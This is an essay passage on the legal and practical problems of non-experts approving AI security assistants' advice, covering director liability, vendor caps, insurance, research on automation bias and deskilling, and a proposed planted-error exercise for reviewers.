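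These are lawyers' readings of the statutes, and Goodwin cites no ruling on a director who relied on AI advice. They also leave a gap if an IT employee pastes an AI assistant's conclusion into a memo and signs it. The director is then relying on an employee, which the law protects if the director reasonably believes the matter is within the employee's competence. The advice is no better, because the employee couldn't check it. A director who never asked whether the employee could check it might still claim to have relied on the employee's competence, though a director who knew the employee couldn't could hardly make that claim.

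Putting an AI expert on the board may not solve the problem. A memo summarised by The D&O Diary warns that other directors might defer to the expert and have less reason to learn about AI themselves. They would then be reviewing a colleague's advice without the expertise to check it.

Directors also have a duty to oversee the company. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), law professor Pierluigi Matera considers how that duty applies when AI does the monitoring. Under Delaware law, directors are liable for failures of oversight only if they acted in bad faith, for example by consciously ignoring a warning. They are not liable just because the AI missed a threat, since they cannot ignore a warning they never received. But if they learn that the system is missing threats and do nothing, a court may infer bad faith. Matera adds that a fall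 in the number of alerts can be as worrying as a rise. Switching off a nightly alert causes such a fall, and most managers would welcome it.

This standard seems to reward directors for not finding out about problems. Most of the teams in Bromiley's survey don't track how many real threats their AI catches, and a board that doesn't ask for the figure won't learn if it is poor. Matera answers that directors must also make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, including ways to validate and review the AI. That helps, but bad faith is difficult to prove, and a board could probably satisfy a court with much less testing than it would need to learn how often its reviewers approve bad advice.

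### Vendors and insurers

Vendors generally leave the checking to the customer. Microsoft tells users of Security Copilot to validate important findings before they isolate production servers, reset privileged accounts or change security policies. It also advises them to compare the assistant's account of a suspicious script with other evidence, such as the record of which programs started which others. An analyst can do that, but an IT generalist who asked for the explanation because they couldn't read the script probably can't interpret that record either.

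This guidance is not a contract, but a vendor in a dispute could point out that the customer hadn't followed it. Contracts for business software also commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at the fees paid over the previous year. If a company pays $6,000 a year for an assistant and loses $25,000 because of its advice, such a cap would leave the company with at least $19,000 of the loss, even if it could prove the assistant was at fault.

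Cyber insurance may cover some of the rest, depending on the policy's wording, so a company should ask its insurer whether losses that follow from AI advice are covered before relying on an assistant. It should also describe its safeguards accurately. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an American electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and the company agreed to the cancellation. An insurer might react similarly if a company said that qualified staff review changes to its monitoring but an office manager actually approves them.

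### If the nightly transfer was a theft

Suppose the IT employee in the running example accepted the assistant's advice and switched off the alert without opening the backup log. The transfer was a theft, and three months later a customer found its files for sale. The company is in Europe and some of the files contain personal data.

| Who | What they did | Whom they answer to | Likely legal position |
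|---|---|---|---|
| IT employee | Approved the advice | The director | Usually little personal liability for an honest mistake, but could lose the job |
| Director | Chose the assistant and let the employee approve its advice | The owners, and regulators where a law such as NIS2 applies | Depends on whether the arrangements were reasonable |
| Consultant | Nothing, unless the employee asked | The company | Liable for careless advice, within the limits of the contract |
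| Vendor | Supplied the assistant | The company | Liable only as far as the contract and local law allow |
| The company | Held the data | Customers and the data protection authority | May owe compensation or a fine |

The AI assistant is missing from the table because it can't answer to anyone, although it did the analysis that everyone relied on.

Under EU data protection law, the company must first notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The authority can then ask whether the company's security was appropriate. The company could explain that an AI system mistook the theft for a backup, but that would not show that it had taken reasonable care.

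Whether the employee is to blame depends on the procedure the company had set up. If it had adopted the one described earlier, the employee had to check the log and get the consultant's agreement before anyone switched off an alert. In that case the employee broke a rule they understood and could have followed, so it is fair to blame them even though they could not have recognised the theft from the alert. If the employee had followed the procedure and the consultant had approved the change, the consultant would have to explain why. The consultant can't claim a lack of technical knowledge, but might reasonably say that nobody had supplied the backup schedule.

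Now suppose there was no procedure. The director bought the assistant, told the employee to deal with its recommendations and never asked whether the employee could check them. The employee is still partly to blame for not opening a log they knew how to read. But the director gave the employee the power to switch off the alarm alone, with no consultant to call, and so has more to explain to the customers.

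## Training reviewers and keeping their skills

A director who lets an IT employee approve AI advice can train the employee as well as provide a procedure. Training can teach security, how AI systems fail, or when to stop and escalate. These subjects differ greatly in how long they take to learn and in which mistakes they help a reviewer catch.

Learning enough security to judge technical advice takes years. In the breast-imaging experiment with trainee radiologists, only those near the end of their training reliably resisted wrong AI estimates. A short course can teach an office manager what a phishing email looks like, but not how to read a disguised command or spot a gap in a recovery plan.

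A non-expert can learn the common ways AI goes wrong in a few hours, although no course can cover mistakes nobody has described yet. They can learn when to escalate just as quickly if the triggers are facts anyone can observe. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 30-minute workshop, similarly aims to teach hospital doctors in training to decide how much scrutiny AI advice needs based on the clinical risk of the task. An office manager needs a simpler rule and somebody to phone because, unlike those doctors, they can't do much of the scrutiny themselves.

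### Warnings

The simplest training is a warning that the AI can be wrong. Skitka tested three versions of this warning on 144 students in the simulated cockpit described earlier, where the computer aid gave six wrong instructions. She told some students that they could check the aid against the gauges and others that they must. A third group also heard that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what errors this causes and how to avoid them.

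| What the students heard | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check | 3.84 |
| They must check | 3.31 |
| They must check, and why people fail to | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a statistically significant difference. It cut the share of wrong instructions that students followed from 64% to 43%, a worthwhile improvement for a few minutes of teaching. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is compatible with Skitka's result if "prevent" means "eliminate", since the explanation reduced the bias but did not remove it.

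The explanation only had to make Skitka's students look at their gauges, so it would probably help less where a reviewer has nothing to look at. Skitka does not report whether it led them to reject more of the correct instructions.

### Practice with mistakes

Practice takes more work to prepare than a warning, because somebody has to create mistakes for people to find. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) measured what practice adds to a warning. In the experiment, 23 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with a computer aid that announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. About half then practised with an aid that worked perfectly. The others practised with one that failed to announce two of ten faults,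 and after each session the experimenter told them how well they had detected the faults.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to announce the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the two groups missed it at similar rates (22% and 18%, respectively). The students who had only heard the warning seem to have learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had from practice.

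The last fault came with a wrong diagnosis. About three-quarters of the students followed it, in almost equal numbers from both groups, so practice made no difference here. This result matters more to someone who approves recommendations, because a missed alarm gives them nothing to approve. The students had practised with an aid that failed to report faults, and they learned to watch for that failure. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, people who practised with wrong diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid reported nothing.

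Practice therefore has to include the kind of mistake the reviewer will face. A course on spotting phishing emails may not help a reviewer who approves firewall changes. Practice also has to teach people what the evidence means, because a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading needed to disprove it.

### Why practice needs feedback

People who can't judge an answer need to be told whether it was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used two-choice questions about science, logic and probability that were hard enough that most people would be non-experts. Students who tried the questions beforehand averaged 47%, slightly worse than guessing. In the experiments, participants discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant. In the opening conversations, the assistant argued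 for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong one with others.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive. Repeated use alone did not teach participants which assistant to trust.

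With feedback, participants learned how much to trust an assistant, which is easier than learning which of its answers are wrong. They resisted false claims better than true ones only when they were already very confident of their own answer. An ordinary security assistant is also right far more often than the unhelpful one. If it is right 95% of the time, someone who gets feedback on five recommendations has a 77% chance of seeing no mistakes (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), and would then reasonably conclude that they should accept its advice. Real attacks are even rarer than these mistakes. An afternoon training session with four planted attacks gives an analyst in a large SOC who meets about one a year as much practice as about four years of work.

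### Teaching how AI fails

A course can also describe the kinds of task that a model tends to fail at. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, whether they would use an AI model for each of 20 exam questions. The participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and answered again. The session took at most 75 minutes, and 18 of the 20 became better at predicting the model's mistakes.

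Earlier research using the same descriptions found that people with AI help did not answer more questions correctly after the lesson. Both results make sense, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one. Stringham and colleagues leave open what people should do if they recognise that they shouldn't use the model but can't do the task themselves. Predicting the mistake may be enough for a reviewer who can escalate.

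The evidence is still thin. Participants saw the same questions before and after the lesson, there was no control group, and the model was GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. The lesson also made predictions worse on some topics. On questions about moral scenarios, participants' accuracy at predicting the model's failures fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied descriptions that didn't fit.

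What reviewers learn about one model may not apply to the next. Stringham and colleagues examined five models, looking for types of school mathematics problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. Two of the models had seven such weaknesses, but GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11% of its mistakes. Someone who had learned to recognize that weakness would have had no warning of the other 89%.

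Some weaknesses should remain when the vendor installs a new model because they don't depend on how capable the model is. For example, an assistant that can't see the backup schedule can mistake data theft for a backup. A non-expert can learn in a few minutes to ask what information the assistant couldn't access.

### Doctors trained to question AI

The best recent trials with planted errors come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

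The doctors who received the errors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning and the others averaged 85%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half of their cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases may have been about twice as large. Using ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

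The trial had no untrained group, so the doctors might have done even worse without the training. But the trial shows that 20 hours of training doesn't make people safe from wrong recommendations, even when they are experts in the subject of the advice. Most companies would give an IT employee less training than that.

A follow-up trial tried adding evidence at the moment of decision. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light that combined ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations.

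This suggests that trained reviewers still benefit from outside evidence, though the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The traffic light may also work less well in practice, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. There was no particular reason for the other models to make the same errors, whereas models often share the mistakes they make on their own.

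### Does experience with AI help?

Using AI does not seem to be enough to teach people to use it well, so companies probably can't just wait for their staff to improve. In the reverse-engineering experiment described earlier, Basque and colleagues asked participants how often they had used AI for such work. Those who answered "often" or "always" sent the assistant an average of 20 queries during a task, compared with 35 for everyone else. They understood the program no better and solved the task no faster.

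The experienced users may have been more cautious because they had seen bad answers before, but caution helps only if it is directed at the wrong answers, and the number of queries doesn't measure that. Someone who asks 20 questions and believes every reply is more exposed to errors than someone who asks 35 and checks the replies. Basque and colleagues infer that people may need no special training to use AI assistants, which is plausible for operating the software. But their data give no reason to think that experience teaches people to catch the software's mistakes. The experiment with consistently wrong assistants suggests that it might not, because everyday use rarely includes feedback.

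### How automation wears away skill

Reviewers can also lose their skills without practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories and power plants where people supervised automatic systems that did most of the work. Engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, but they still rely on a person to notice when the machine does it badly. That person needs skills that come from doing the task, which they no longer get to practice. Later supervisors also lack the years of manual work that the first supervisors of an automated plant can draw on. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

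The argument applies to the nightly backup. The employee knows the schedule because they set it up, and they remember it because they look at the log. Once a rule silences the alert whenever the log contains a matching job, they have no reason to open the log. If an AI agent later takes over setting up the backups, the employee loses the local knowledge that made their approval useful. Bainbridge suggested letting operators take control briefly during each shift or practice on a simulator. A similar measure here would be for the employee to check one night's transfer by hand every month.

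Casner, Geven and colleagues later measured some of this loss by testing 16 airline pilots in a simulator (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots' hand-flying had mostly held up, but they had more trouble with the mental work that computers usually do, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. The second finding matters more for people who review AI advice, because their work is almost entirely mental.

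In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one growth of a type that can turn into cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

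No comparable measurement seems to exist for security staff. One analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues compared the danger to people losing the ability to read maps, and predicted a generation of analysts who could not work without AI. Goldfarb (2026) worries in *Is AI Making Us Worse at Cybersecurity?* about critical thinking in situations that no playbook covers. These are predictions, and the Polish result is the best reason to take them seriously.

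### Will juniors still become experts?

Junior analysts have traditionally learned by sorting routine alerts, the work that companies most want to automate. If nobody does that work by hand, it is unclear where the next senior analysts will come from. A shortage of senior analysts would also affect non-expert reviewers, who need someone more knowledgeable to escalate to.

Some SOCs report the opposite experience. A security chief told Thurner and colleagues that his company trains newcomers with an AI system that draws on its own documents, particularly at an office in India where staff turnover is high. The system writes lessons for different topics and skill levels, generates new questions each time so that nobody can memorise old answers, and awards badges to certify what people have learned. He said training had become much faster. A security engineer elsewhere was pleased that juniors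 now take their questions to an AI tool, which left senior staff more time for important work.

These accounts describe systems in use, while the fear of a lost generation is about the future. But both come from people who run or built the systems, and both report on speed, not on whether newcomers can tell when the AI is wrong. If one AI system writes both the lesson and the test, a newcomer could pass the test by repeating the system's mistake and earn a badge. When juniors stop asking seniors questions, the seniors also stop hearing what the juniors have misunderstood.

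A study of programmers suggests that how learners use an AI assistant affects how much they learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior developers learned an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who worked with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the tested skill closest to reviewing. However, some of the people who used AI to explain things, not just to produce the code, did well.

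An AI tutor could plausibly produce experts faster if it makes newcomers attempt each alert before it reveals an answer. If it just gives them verdicts, they could come to depend on it. An employer could check whether newcomers have gained expertise or become dependent by giving them planted errors to judge without the tool after a year. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two approaches using such a test.

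### What the law requires people to learn

Official texts require or describe training, but mostly in general terms. The original Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which applied from February 2025, required organisations that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that staff who work with them had sufficient AI literacy, taking account of their knowledge, experience and training. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with a requirement that the Commission and national governments encourage training in AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus then amended the Act in July 2026, so a company should check its current duty in the amended text, not in older guidance. Neither the original article nor the Commission's proposal included a test of whether staff can detect wrong advice.

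Two other EU laws require training for managers. Under Article 20(2) of the NIS2 directive, members of management bodies must take training that enables them to identify risks and assess how their organisation manages them. Governments must also encourage organisations to offer similar training to employees regularly. Article 5(4) of DORA, which covers financial firms, requires members of the management body to keep their knowledge of technology risks up to date, including through regular training. Neither provision requires an exam or mentions AI advice. Even so, a director who has taken such training might ask whether the IT employee who approves AI advice can check it.

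In the United States, the NICE framework lists the tasks, knowledge and skills involved in security work, so that employers and colleges can describe jobs and courses in the same terms. Its AI content includes a competency area called AI Security, which covers protecting AI systems from attack and limiting the harm that they or their users can do. Noticing that an AI system has misclassified data theft as a backup is a different skill. The framework is voluntary and does not include a test of anyone's skills. A company could therefore follow all of these texts and still not know whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

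### An exercise for the IT employee

The company of 60 could find out in an afternoon. Its consultant prepares 36 recommendations in the assistant's usual format, using copies of real alerts and records, and divides them into two rounds of 18. In each round, 12 recommendations are right and six are wrong:

- Two conflict with the company's own records, such as a "backup" on a night when the log shows that the job failed.
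- Two rest on a false technical claim, for example that a command only reads a file when it also deletes it.
- Two leave out something important, such as advice to change the password of a stolen mailbox without looking for rules that forward its mail.

The employee has two minutes to approve, reject or escalate each recommendation. They can open the backup software and other records, and they write down the fact they checked. After the first round, the consultant goes through every answer and points out either the evidence that would have exposed the mistake or the sign that the employee should have escalated. The second round uses new cases.

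| Result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Mistakes stopped that a company record contradicts | Use of local knowledge |
| Technical errors and omissions escalated | Recognition of the limits of their knowledge |
| Right recommendations rejected | False override rate |
| Right recommendations escalated | Cost in the consultant's time |
| Recorded facts that would differ if the advice were wrong | Whether they checked or only read |

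An employee who escalates the command that deletes a file has fully succeeded, even without understanding the command, because the exercise tests whether they can apply the company's procedure.

Suppose the employee stops two of the six mistakes in the first round and five of six in the second. Even if the feedback had taught them nothing, chance would produce a result at least this good about one time in eight. Their decisions on the correct recommendations matter too. If they reject one of 12 in the first round and six of 12 in the second, they have mainly become more suspicious.

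A third of the recommendations in the exercise are wrong, far more than in ordinary use. The consultant should tell the employee this afterwards, because otherwise they may learn that the assistant is unreliable instead of how to recognise its mistakes. A shorter round with new cases three months later would measure how much the employee has retained. The company can compare those scores with how the employee handles errors that the consultant plants in the ordinary queue. If they reject most of the wrong recommendations in the exercise but approve similar ones at work, more lessons are unlikely to help, and the company should first try giving them fewer recommendations to review.
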